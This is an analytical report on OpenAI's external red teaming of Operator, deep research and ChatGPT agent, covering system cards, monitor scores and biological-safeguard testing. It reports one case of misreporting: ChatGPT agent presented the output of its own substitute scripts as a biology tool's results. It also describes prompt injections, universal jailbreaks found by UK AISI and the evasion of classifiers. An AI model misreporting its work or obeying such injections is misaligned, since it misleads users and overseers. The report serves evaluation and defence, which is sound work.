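# External red teaming of OpenAI's Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent

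## How OpenAI used outside testers before its agents

In external red teaming, people outside a company try to make its AI model or product fail or cause harm, so that the company can fix the faults. OpenAI has used outside testers since 2022, when it was preparing the image generator DALL-E 2. The systems they tested before OpenAI's agents mostly answered prompts with text, images or speech. In 2025 OpenAI released three agents that use the web on a user's behalf: Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent.

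OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025. It uses its own web browser, looking at screenshots of a page and clicking, typing and scrolling to do tasks such as filling in a form or ordering groceries. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI offered it as a research preview only to US subscribers on Pro, a paid ChatGPT plan. Deep research followed on 2 February, again for Pro subscribers first. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it searches and reads for 5 to 30 minutes, then writes a report with citations. It cannot operate websites as Operator does. ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July, combines the two and adds a terminal for running code and connectors to apps such as Gmail. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI promised access to Pro users that day and to the cheaper Plus plan and the Team plan over the next few days. The rollout to all three finished on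 24 July, according to a company post reproduced by BGR in *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide*.

OpenAI published a system card for each product. A system card is a developer's report on the risks, tests and safeguards of a model or product, and it is usually the main public account of what outside testers did. All three cards discuss two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, email or file that lead an agent to act against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) shows an example in which a user asked Operator to check an inbox, and an email there contained instructions to fill in a survey. Operator stopped and asked the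 user whether to proceed.

The cards also report ratings under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating severe risks and deciding which safeguards a release needs. The version that applied to Operator and deep research rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical on cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could release a model to the public only if it rated Medium or below after safeguards, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025 and covers three areas of capability. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent under this version and treated it as High capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System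 Card* (2025) states that such a release requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Deciding whether safeguards meet that condition depends heavily on whether someone has tried hard to break them.

### How a campaign runs

Two months before releasing Operator, OpenAI published a white paper on how it runs external red teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a campaign as a sequence of steps: choose the testers, decide which version of the model they get, give them instructions and an interface, then turn their findings into evaluations. The white paper is dated 21 November 2024 and appeared on a public preprint server in March 2025.

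To choose testers, OpenAI staff who have seen early results first identify areas where a new model might be dangerous, and for each area they ask who could harm whom, and how. The outside testers can then add to the list or make it more specific. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs of autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misinformation and on bias in how pictures represent people. The testers may be individual experts, academic groups or firms that sell red teaming.

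What testers can find depends on which version of the model they get. An early snapshot without safeguards gives some idea of the model's raw abilities, but it tends to be awkward to use, and its safety results will not match those of the released product. OpenAI's later system cards use the term "helpful-only" for a version without the usual refusal training, which the company uses to measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed. A version with some safeguards lets testers try the refusals. A near-final version with product-level protections is closer to the released product, though Ahmad and colleagues note that it may still lack the enforcement and abuse detection that OpenAI runs in production. Only the released product has all the protections, so by OpenAI's own account, no test before release covers exactly what people will use.

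Instructions to testers range from open-ended exploration to a fixed list of domains and threats. Testers may use the API, which suits testing at volume; the consumer product, which is closer to real use; or a special tool that shows several answers side by side. They usually report each finding as a prompt with the model's response, a category and a severity rating.

After the campaign, OpenAI's staff decide whether each example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, so the company has the last word on what counts as a fault. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and developers may disagree about acceptable behaviour. The good examples become seeds for automated evaluations, which are easy to rerun on later models and are probably the most durable product of a campaign. With DALL-E 3, open-ended testing exposed gaps around misinformation, sexual content and self-harm.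 OpenAI took testers' prompts in some of these areas, had GPT-4 generate many more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote the bad ones.

The paper also describes other limits of red teaming. A campaign captures one moment, while models and products keep changing after release. It takes a lot of time and money. It can harm testers, who spend hours with disturbing material, and it can produce dangerous knowledge, since a newly found jailbreak also helps people who want to misuse the model. Testers with business or research interests get early access that their competitors do not. And as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an expert-level answer is dangerous. The paper's conclusion adds that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and some form of accountability for the risks it uncovers, which a campaign cannot provide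 by itself. In the process the paper describes, OpenAI picks the testers, the version they test and the policy against which it judges the results.

### The Red Teaming Network

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that the selection of testers "introduces some biases" and probably influenced which risks they noticed. In September 2023, the company created the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of vetted experts it can call on to test particular models and products. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the open call for members on 19 September.

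The call listed more than two dozen fields, from chemistry and cybersecurity to anthropology, child safety and law. OpenAI asked for people from a range of countries and language backgrounds who had demonstrated expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest. They did not need experience with AI. Applications closed on 1 December 2023. In an earlier copy of its page, OpenAI said there might be future rounds.

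OpenAI selects members project by project, so they should not expect to test every model, and a member's contribution could be as little as 5 to 10 hours in a year. OpenAI pays members for the time they spend on a project, but the page does not give the rate. Members work under a non-disclosure agreement, and some of their work may stay confidential indefinitely, though they remain free to publish their own research. OpenAI says it has "historically published many" of its red teaming findings, but this does not give members the right to publish findings that the company leaves out.

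That fits poorly with one purpose given in the white paper, where Ahmad and colleagues say that independent experts reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Outside testers do bring knowledge and a distance from the product team that employees lack. But a tester whom the developer selects, pays and binds to confidentiality is independent only in a limited sense. OpenAI's page describes the Network as a complement to outside governance such as third-party audits, and a footnote warns that using the term "red teaming" loosely can create "false assurances".

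The Network is one of several ways OpenAI works with outside testers. By February 2025, the company had worked with METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate advanced models. It also had agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both government institutes had tested the capabilities of OpenAI's o1 models. In December 2024, OpenAI had also invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models.

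### What the GPT-4o card disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, is the best earlier example of what the company could tell the public about such testing. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first model to take in and produce speech without converting it to text, which brought new risks such as voice imitation. More than 100 outside testers worked on it, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. The card divides their work into four phases. A "checkpoint" here is a saved version of a model still in development.

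| Phase | Testers | Version tested | Means of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints; audio and text in and out; single exchanges only | Internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards; images added as input; single and longer conversations | Internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved safeguards; images added as output; longer conversations | Internal tool |
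| 4 | 65 | Final candidates; audio and video in, audio out, in real time | ChatGPT's iPhone app |

The numbers add up to 170, so some people presumably took part more than once. The card gives the order of the phases but dates only the campaign as a whole, from early March to late June 2024, so it is unclear how long the 65 people in the last phase had with the near-final model. Testing of GPT-4o through the programming interface was still going on when the card appeared.

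Even so, the card comes close to covering the list of things that Ahmad and colleagues later said a developer might disclose: which versions people tested and when, the categories they covered, their backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. It names the testers' fields and the risks they examined, including fraud, impersonation, bias and the identification of people from their voices. It also describes how OpenAI responded to at least one finding. On rare occasions during testing, the model started to answer in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI restricted it to preset voices and built a separate classifier that cuts off the audio if the voice deviates from them. In the company's internal evaluations, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

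OpenAI still cites this card. Its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* cites the card for a "detailed description", just before discussing third-party assessors. The card has enough detail for outsiders to ask sensible questions about who had access to what, though it doesn't prove that the testing was thorough, and its table of phases doesn't include a count of faults. The cards for Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent should give outsiders at least enough detail to ask the same questions.

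### Why an agent is harder to test

Testers of GPT-4o typed or spoke to the model, and any bad answer went to someone who was looking for one. An agent can also send an email or charge a credit card by mistake. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model behind Operator on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 errors. Five were severe or hard to undo, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

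A chatbot tester can ask for something harmful and only get a reply, but an agent might actually do it, which limits what testers can safely try. OpenAI advised Operator's outside testers to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, and in some cases they built mock websites, databases and emails to demonstrate an attack. The company wrote that, as a result, their findings "may not fully capture the worst-case real-world risks". For example, testing whether an agent would empty a bank account requires a fake bank, which is never exactly like a real one. Closed test environments can also fail to contain the models. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a configuration error had given models access to the public internet during hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline, run by an outside security firm called Irregular.

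Agents also read material written by strangers, so testers have to play the author of any page, email or document the agent might open, as well as the hostile user they would play when testing a chatbot for jailbreaks. Defenses against attacks through outside material were still the weaker ones in 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that one version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat, against an average of 3.77% when the malicious instructions arrived through tools and outside content. The two figures come from different tests, so they indicate which defenses were weaker but are a poor guide to the size of the gap.

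Testing methods also had to change. A prompt paired with a response, which documents a chat well, is a poor record of an agent that visits thirty pages and goes wrong on the twentieth. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that documentation would have to change as models began calling tools and other systems, and they listed purchases and financial transactions among possible test areas. Eighteen months later, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI wrote that many earlier evaluations had "treated models like chatbots".

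A test of the model alone misses the protections built into the product. Operator's model may fall for a prompt injection without the user being harmed, because the product asks for confirmation before it sends an email, pauses on sensitive sites when the user looks away, and has a second model watching the screen for suspicious instructions. Such a test can also miss dangers that the product adds, such as access to accounts where the user is already logged in. The ChatGPT agent system card cautions that its prompt injection scores measure the model's behaviour without the other defences. Results also become outdated quickly when OpenAI adds a tool or retunes a monitor. ChatGPT agent had stronger controls than Operator, but OpenAI still judged its overall risk to be higher because it had more tools and would reach more people.

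## Operator and deep research, January to May 2025

According to Operator's system card, staff from OpenAI's safety, security and product teams first tested a version with no safeguards, under instructions to step in before the model caused any real harm. OpenAI added a first set of safeguards based on what the staff found, then asked outside testers to get around them with jailbreaks and prompt injections.

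This order makes sense because a model with a live browser and no safeguards could do damage, and a company can supervise a few employees more closely than testers spread over twenty countries. The drawback is that, as far as the card shows, no outsider ever used the unprotected model. OpenAI also doesn't mention outsiders in the tests behind Operator's Preparedness Framework ratings, such as one in which the model completed 1% of a set of tasks involving online biology tools and suppliers.

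### Who tested Operator, and under what limits

The outside testers together spoke two dozen languages. The text of the card doesn't give their number, when they worked or for how many hours, which is less detail than in the GPT-4o card, which gave a headcount for each phase. The credits at the end name 48 people and two organisations, Scale AI and Lysios LLC, but not how many people each organisation used. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025), a post from March, comes closest to giving a date when it mentions testing "before launching CUA in Operator last year". CUA, the Computer-Using Agent, is the model behind Operator. Since Operator launched in January 2025, OpenAI either got the year wrong or meant that the testing took place in 2024.

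The security consultancy ControlPlane describes how its employee Torin van den Bulk tested GPT-4o, Operator, o3-mini and deep research in *OpenAI*, a case study on its website. According to the firm, testing began on live checkpoints and changed as OpenAI adjusted the safeguards. The page is an advertisement, and most of its figures come from OpenAI's own system cards, so it is poor evidence of what the testing achieved.

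OpenAI's advice to avoid real harm also limited what the testers could find, since an attack on a mock inbox can't show how far the damage would spread through a user's real accounts. OpenAI gave this gap as a reason to release Operator to a limited group first, so that it could monitor real use and strengthen the safeguards before expanding access. Ordinary use by the first subscribers therefore served as some of the testing that the red teamers couldn't do.

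OpenAI writes that the outside testers still found "key vulnerabilities" and that these led to more safeguards. It doesn't list or count the vulnerabilities.

### Operator's prompt injection scores

The card reports that OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled some older version of the model and reran them with different levels of protection. The model was susceptible 62% of the time without safeguards and 47% with written instructions as its only protection. The final model was susceptible 23% of the time, or in about seven of the 31 scenarios. OpenAI's staff reviewed the results and judged only one case truly concerning, which a separate monitor caught.

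These figures show that OpenAI repaired many of the weaknesses it knew about, but not how often a new attack would succeed, because a real attacker can study the finished product and keep trying until something works. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it used the 31 scenarios in the model's training. If it did, part of the improvement may be specific to those scenarios. The starting figure is just as hard to generalise from, since each scenario was included because some version had already failed on it.

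OpenAI tested the monitor, the second model that watches Operator's screen, on 77 attempts taken from red teaming sessions. The monitor caught 99% of them (its recall), and 90% of its alarms were correct (its precision). The one attempt it missed was a borderline case that had not worked on Operator. On 13,704 ordinary screens, it raised 46 false alarms, about one in 300.

After testers made new discoveries in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% within a day. If both figures refer to the same 77 attempts, misses fell from 16 to one. This is the best example in the card of red teaming improving the product, and the speed of the fix is impressive. But the 99% was measured on attacks that OpenAI had just studied. For attacks that nobody at OpenAI has seen yet, the earlier 79% is probably the better guide, and even that may be too high if the 77 included older attempts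 that the monitor already recognised.

It's also unclear how much of this work outsiders did. OpenAI mentions only "red-teaming sessions", some of which its own staff held. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI launches Operator, an AI agent that can operate your computer*, a reposted news story about the launch, the monitor caught all but one attempt in an early "internal" session. That account is second-hand, and the reporter may have paraphrased loosely, but it is a reason not to credit the monitor's score to outside testers.

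### Later versions of Operator

On 11 March OpenAI offered the model behind Operator to selected developers through its API, and added a section to the system card. Developers could now run the model on a whole computer as well as in a browser, so a successful prompt injection could do more harm. They could also automate spam or fraud at greater volume. The model was less reliable outside the browser, and completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer use on which people score 72.4%.

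OpenAI ran further red teaming on jailbreaks, harmful mistakes outside the browser and cases where the model failed to ask for confirmation. It concluded that the existing safeguards helped but left "potential for mistakes or developer misuse", and gave no figures. The card mentions "developers testing" the model, which could mean outside customers or OpenAI's own engineers. The launch post mentions "additional safety evaluations and red teaming" but doesn't clarify this, so the March work can't confidently be counted as outside testing.

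On 23 May OpenAI replaced the model in Operator with one based on o3, a much stronger reasoning model. The API version kept the old model. In an addendum, OpenAI (2025) reports no new outside testing and credits no testers. OpenAI mostly reran January's evaluations. Susceptibility on the prompt injection test fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one of the test's 31 scenarios. The model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, up from 92%. The monitor, which OpenAI calls the "primary layer of defense", hadn't changed. OpenAI's staff also reviewed nine scenarios by hand for leaks of private data and judged the remaining risk to be low.

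One comparison in the addendum looks wrong. On StrongREJECT, an academic set of jailbreaks, OpenAI lists 0.97 for the new Operator and 0.37 for the old one. But the January card gives 0.37 as GPT-4o's score and 0.66 as Operator's. The two documents name the measure differently, so there may be another explanation, but someone probably copied the wrong column, which made the improvement look about twice as large as it was. An outside reviewer with both documents could have caught the discrepancy in minutes.

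Outsiders did assess o3 itself. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI lists the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the groups it had worked with, and cites the o3 system card as a place where it reports their findings. That work is relevant to what the underlying model can do, but much less informative about whether the new Operator would obey a hostile web page, since that also depends on the computer-use training OpenAI added afterwards.

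### What testers found in deep research

Deep research can't send an email or place an order, so its testers focused mostly on what it might tell people. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) lists the areas they covered: privacy and personal information, disallowed content, and OpenAI's overlapping categories of regulated, dangerous and risky advice. OpenAI also asked them to try jailbreaks and prompt injections.

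The testers got past some of the model's refusals. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many attempts they made or how many worked, but it describes one case in which an outside tester used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting and facilitating violence. This information may already have been public, but the danger is that deep research collects it in one place, which is also why it is useful to other people.

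Testers also noticed that deep research, in its written reasoning, hallucinated access to tools it didn't have. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted this finding in a blog post with the same title as the card, *Deep research System Card*. He also raised a problem that is harder to test for. Readers can check a citation, but they can't easily spot an important fact the model never found.

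The most detailed result from human testers comes from a ranking exercise on risky advice, such as help with planning an attack. Testers wrote conversations that drew out behaviour they considered unsafe, then ranked the answers of several models with web browsing by safety. They judged deep research safer than GPT-4o in 59.2% of pairings and safer than o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, in 45.4%. Both figures have a margin of 3.9 points, so deep research ranked between the other two models. OpenAI never states that these testers were external, but they probably were, because it refers readers to this part of the system card in its passage on external red teaming.

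A ranking can't show whether any answer was acceptable, since the safer of two answers may still be dangerous. OpenAI also turned the conversations, whose prompts people had written to provoke unsafe answers, into an automated test. Deep research's answers passed as safe 67% of the time, compared with 61% for o3-mini and 40% for GPT-4o. The human ranking had instead placed o3-mini above deep research. OpenAI reports both results without discussing the conflict. Perhaps the automated grader only marked each answer safe or unsafe, while people could also judge which of two unsafe answers was worse.

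The same card shows how much a score depends on where the test came from. OpenAI reran the hardest examples from o3-mini's red teaming on four models. Deep research passed 50% of them and o3-mini passed 24%, the lowest score of the four. OpenAI says this was expected because people had picked those conversations for making o3-mini fail.

OpenAI built a new test for prompt injection, and after safety training the attacks worked twice in 1,166 tries. All five types of attack aimed to change the model's answer, for instance by making it advertise a website. None tried to make it leak a user's data, the other harm OpenAI describes. OpenAI guards against leaks partly by restricting which web addresses the model can open. It expects some real attacks to be "more advanced than our evaluation set", and it doesn't report separate results for the outside testers' injections.

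### Biology experts and returning testers

Biosecurity experts from the firm Signature Science did the most specialised outside work on deep research. They tested whether a research version without the released model's extra safety training could help design new biological threats. They found it meaningfully better at generating ideas than o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. But none of the 31 design scenarios analysed reached a "high" or "critical" level, and the model couldn't produce an answer that was both novel and technically feasible.

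OpenAI then consulted a different group of experts, who had access to versions with and without the safeguards. They concluded that deep research wouldn't fully enable an average novice to create a biological threat. They based this on the evaluations OpenAI showed them and on "limited use of the model", so their work was closer to a review of OpenAI's evidence than to an independent test. OpenAI doesn't say how many experts were in either group or how much time they had.

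Those omissions are more serious here than in Operator's card. OpenAI rated deep research Medium for chemical and biological risk, but warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That ability would have meant a High rating, and the rules at the time barred release unless safeguards reduced the risk. Willison called the warning "slightly unsettling". When a model is this close to a High rating, it matters a great deal how many experts tested it and for how long.

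The deep research credits name 33 people and one organisation, Lysios LLC. They omit Signature Science, so they are not a full record of the outsiders involved. Of the 33 people, 19 also appear in Operator's credits, and the two lists together name 62 people. Reusing testers makes sense for two products that launched ten days apart, since people who have already attacked one agent need less time to learn the next. It also means that more than half of the people named for deep research brought the same expertise and blind spots to both products.

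### The late system card

OpenAI released deep research to Pro subscribers on 2 February without a system card. The table lists later events, mostly from dated notes OpenAI added to its launch post. AIwire's *OpenAI Expands Access to Deep Research* (2025) confirms that the release on 25 February covered the Plus, Team, Edu and Enterprise plans.

| Date in 2025 | Who got access | What OpenAI published about testing |
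|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Pro users | A promise of "even more rigorous testing" before Plus users got access |
| 3 February | No change | A note that it had tested the model and rated it Medium, with a card to follow when Plus users got access |
| 5 February | Pro users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | Nothing new |
| 25 February | Plus, Team, Edu and Enterprise users | The system card |
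| 24 April | Free users, through a lighter version based on o4-mini | Nothing about testing in the update |

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI the previous autumn, objected at once, saying he was sorry to see no system card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming". He couldn't tell from the launch post whether OpenAI had run only automated tests so far, or whether it would withdraw the product if later testing produced a High rating. He supported gradual release in principle, but not the idea that "anything goes" as long as a product costs $200 a month.

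Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quoted Brundage in *We're in Deep Research*. He thought the product was probably safe but pointed out that outsiders had no way to know. He considered the release "strongly against the spirit" of the voluntary pledges that AI companies had made at the White House and in Seoul, which he read as calling for safety information with every significant new public model. He also suspected that OpenAI had hurried because of R1, a rival model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

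When Mowshowitz contacted OpenAI, the company sent him the statement that also appears in the note of 3 February. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI does its Preparedness testing before any release, even a limited one, but considers itself obliged to publish the results only when a model reaches Plus users, free users or the API. This position has some merit, because Pro users had 100 queries a month on a slow product and OpenAI could monitor their use. Mowshowitz had some sympathy with that argument, but replied that anyone could pay the $200 and could open several accounts to get more queries.

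OpenAI's release of Operator ten days earlier also counts against its position. Operator launched only to Pro users in the United States, yet OpenAI published its system card the same day, which showed that it could publish a card for a Pro-only release. It chose to launch deep research before that product's card was ready.

The evidence that OpenAI published late is stronger than the evidence that it tested late. Nobody disputes that Pro users had the product for 23 days before they could read the card. The delay also led people to suspect that OpenAI had skipped testing. In *OpenAI releases deep research agent*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter linked to Brundage's post and asked whether there had been "no preparedness evaluations" at all. OpenAI says it had carried out these evaluations.

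It is harder to establish whether outsiders tested deep research before its launch on 2 February. On its web page for the card, *Deep research System Card* (2025), OpenAI says it carried out external red teaming "prior to releasing" the product. But the sentence is identical to the one on Operator's page except for the product's name, and "releasing" could refer to either the launch or the wider release later in February. The note of 3 February mentions safety testing, evaluations and governance reviews, but no outside testers. In the card itself, OpenAI writes that it used the time before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks", so some of the human testing came after the launch. The card doesn't identify the testers or the risks they examined.

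ControlPlane writes that OpenAI made "post-launch" fixes to early weaknesses in deep research, especially in prompt injection and risky advice. If that is accurate, the first subscribers used a less protected version than the one in the card's tables, but ControlPlane's statement comes from a marketing page, which is weak evidence. Outside testers most likely did some of their work before 2 February and some after it. OpenAI could resolve the question by giving dates for the ranking exercise and Signature Science's review.

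## ChatGPT agent, July 2025

When OpenAI released Operator and deep research, it could argue that neither model was capable enough to help cause a catastrophe. It was less sure about ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High capability in biology, but its earlier models were already close and this one was somewhat better, so the company applied the rating as a precaution. That seems right, since the safeguards would have been ready too late if OpenAI had waited for proof.

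Some of the press reported the precautionary rating as a finding. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, wrote that the rating means the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although the article also quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying the company couldn't be sure of this.

### Why OpenAI had to test the safeguards

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards that a High rating requires are good enough for release, relying on a report that includes evidence of how well they work. The company's leaders make the final decision. This process required test results before launch, but the results didn't have to come from outsiders. OpenAI promises third-party testing of safeguards only if it decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available.

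OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse help with biological weapons and to give only general answers about research that could be misused. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second model reads those and blocks dangerous content. OpenAI can also ban users. Some testers examined what the model could do without these protections, and others tried to get past them.

| Testers | People | Time | What they used |
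|---|---|---|---|
| Signature Science | Not given | Not given | Model without safeguards |
| SecureBio | 8 | About 10 hours for one part, otherwise not given | Helpful-only model |
| Invited biosafety experts | 7 | 3 to 5 hours each | Helpful-only model |
| Red Teaming Network biologists | 16 | Not given | Pre-release product with early safeguards |
| FAR.AI | Not given | 40 hours over two weeks | Not given |
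| UK AISI | Not given | Four rounds, starting in May | Prototypes and internal information |
| CAISI | Not given | Not given | Prototypes |
| Novices | 33 to 48 per quiz group | Two one-hour quizzes each | Pre-release product |
| Cybersecurity organisations | "Several" | Not given | Not given |

### What the model could do without safeguards

Signature Science, which had also tested deep research, looked at whether the model could help design new biological threats. Its experts found that the model summarised the published literature well but added little beyond existing resources. OpenAI reports that they rated no conversation "Critical", but doesn't say how many scenarios they tested or whether any reached "high". For deep research, OpenAI had reported that none of 31 scenarios reached "high" or "critical".

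SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, did the most detailed evaluation of the agent's capabilities. It found the agent about as good as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. A model no better than o3 would score four or more at most about 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap is a poor guide to how the two compare in general.

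When the agent couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. Two SecureBio virologists spent about 10 hours questioning the agent manually and found that it could handle a complex request, from background knowledge to practical help, in a single interaction. They also examined how willing it was to answer dangerous questions, though a helpful-only model's willingness is weak evidence of the released model's.

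Partway through SecureBio's work, the product seems to have changed. The agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. It scored below o3 on the two sets of questions SecureBio was testing at the time, 20 questions in total. OpenAI discloses this but doesn't explain the change or mention a rerun. The results on those questions are therefore of little use for judging the agent that OpenAI released. Testing one fixed version of the model throughout would have avoided the problem.

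The seven invited experts rated the agent's success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. It answered knowledge questions about as well as a specialist but was less reliable when using tools. They thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills, and some of the agent's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts were more worried about a novice with resources who kept trying, which a session of 3 to 5 hours is too short to test.

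### Attempts to break the biological safeguards

The 16 members of the Red Teaming Network all had PhDs relevant to biosafety and had worked on earlier biological red teaming for OpenAI. Their main goal was to find universal jailbreaks. OpenAI asked them to submit conversations they believed were unsafe, with a scoring sheet based on its account of how someone might build a weapon. They submitted 110 of these and flagged another 69 as safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had refused too much.

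Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk threshold. OpenAI says it either fixed each of these before launch or decided that the content was allowed. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so the number it considered faults is unknown. It also doesn't publish the threshold or say whether any of the 16 was a universal jailbreak. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because testers submitted only conversations they thought worth reporting and OpenAI doesn't say how many others they tried.

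OpenAI turned prompts from this campaign into an automated test. The model alone responded safely to 88% of them, compared with 78% for o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI hadn't rated High. The monitor that checks biological conversations caught 84% of the dangerous content in a separate set, which included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of it. The two failure rates can't reliably be multiplied to estimate that about 2% of attacks would succeed, because the test sets are different and a prompt that gets past the model may be more likely than average to get past the monitor too.

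FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found three partial vulnerabilities, each defeating some but not all layers of protection. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, which could be a single point of failure. It still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. FAR.AI later tested GPT-5, released that August, and reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that the model's safeguards were stronger than those of o3.

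UK AISI had the deepest access and found the most serious problems. It began with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, and over four rounds it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it patched all seven. When the system card came out, OpenAI had not yet shared the updated system with UK AISI for further testing, so UK AISI had not confirmed that the patches worked.

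OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (September 2025) describes how UK AISI tested the safeguards. UK AISI had access to helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI could switch off individual protections so that the testers could examine the others separately, and it disabled account bans. The two teams met roughly once a week from May until the release of GPT-5. During that period, UK AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, including some about configuration faults that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

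This is much closer to an investigation than anything in the Operator or deep research system cards. Real attackers wouldn't have the testers' access, so some of the faults would have been much harder for them to find. But inside knowledge also makes such testing efficient, which matters because testers have only a few months to find faults that attackers can spend years looking for.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI concluded the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of its work, UK AISI could still find universal attacks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably notice a real attacker and ban the account. That is reassuring if OpenAI can also recognise the same person using a new account. UK AISI's conclusion also covers work that continued into August, so it may describe a better system than the one OpenAI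 launched in July.

The September post mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing on biological safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives the same figure as the total for all of that model's red teaming, including work on violent attacks and prompt injection, so the figure is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI also used the red teaming to test its enforcement. It sent two days of the testers' traffic through its normal review process, which flagged every active tester, and staff banned the accounts. This suggests the process can catch people who make many dangerous requests, but it might miss a patient attacker who makes fewer.

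The testing clearly made the product safer but, as with Operator, fixing the known faults doesn't show how hard it would have been to find another. A fresh team attacking the final version, with a record of its hours and failures, would have given a better idea. OpenAI accepted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions. Testing began on 29 July, 12 days after launch, and participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering everything they found.

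### The novice study

OpenAI also tested whether the agent, with its safeguards on, helped people who knew little biology. It first tried out the method on Red Teaming Network members without a biosafety background. A vendor then recruited contractors trained in other areas of science and technology. After at least a day getting used to the agent, each person took two one-hour quizzes about producing a biological agent, either anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. They could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and ChatGPT agent for the other. OpenAI reports these average scores, with 95% confidence intervals:

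| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

People with the agent scored about six points higher on abrin and one point lower on anthrax. OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than a Cohen's d of 0.6, where Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Neither result was significant (p = 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax), and OpenAI concluded that the agent didn't have a large effect.

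That conclusion is fair. If the true effect on the abrin quiz had been 0.6, or about 14 points given the spread of scores, a result this low would have occurred only about 5% of the time. On the anthrax quiz, where 0.6 is about 16 points, the result would have been even rarer. But the test does not rule out smaller effects, and an agent that raised everyone's score by ten points would almost always have passed.

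In the published figures, the agent's effect on the abrin quiz is about 0.25, with a 95% range from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the agent may have given no help or quite a lot. The group sizes also don't quite match. If each person took one quiz with the agent and the other without it, the 38 people who took the abrin quiz unaided should have taken the anthrax quiz with the agent, but only 33 scores appear, and OpenAI doesn't explain the missing five.

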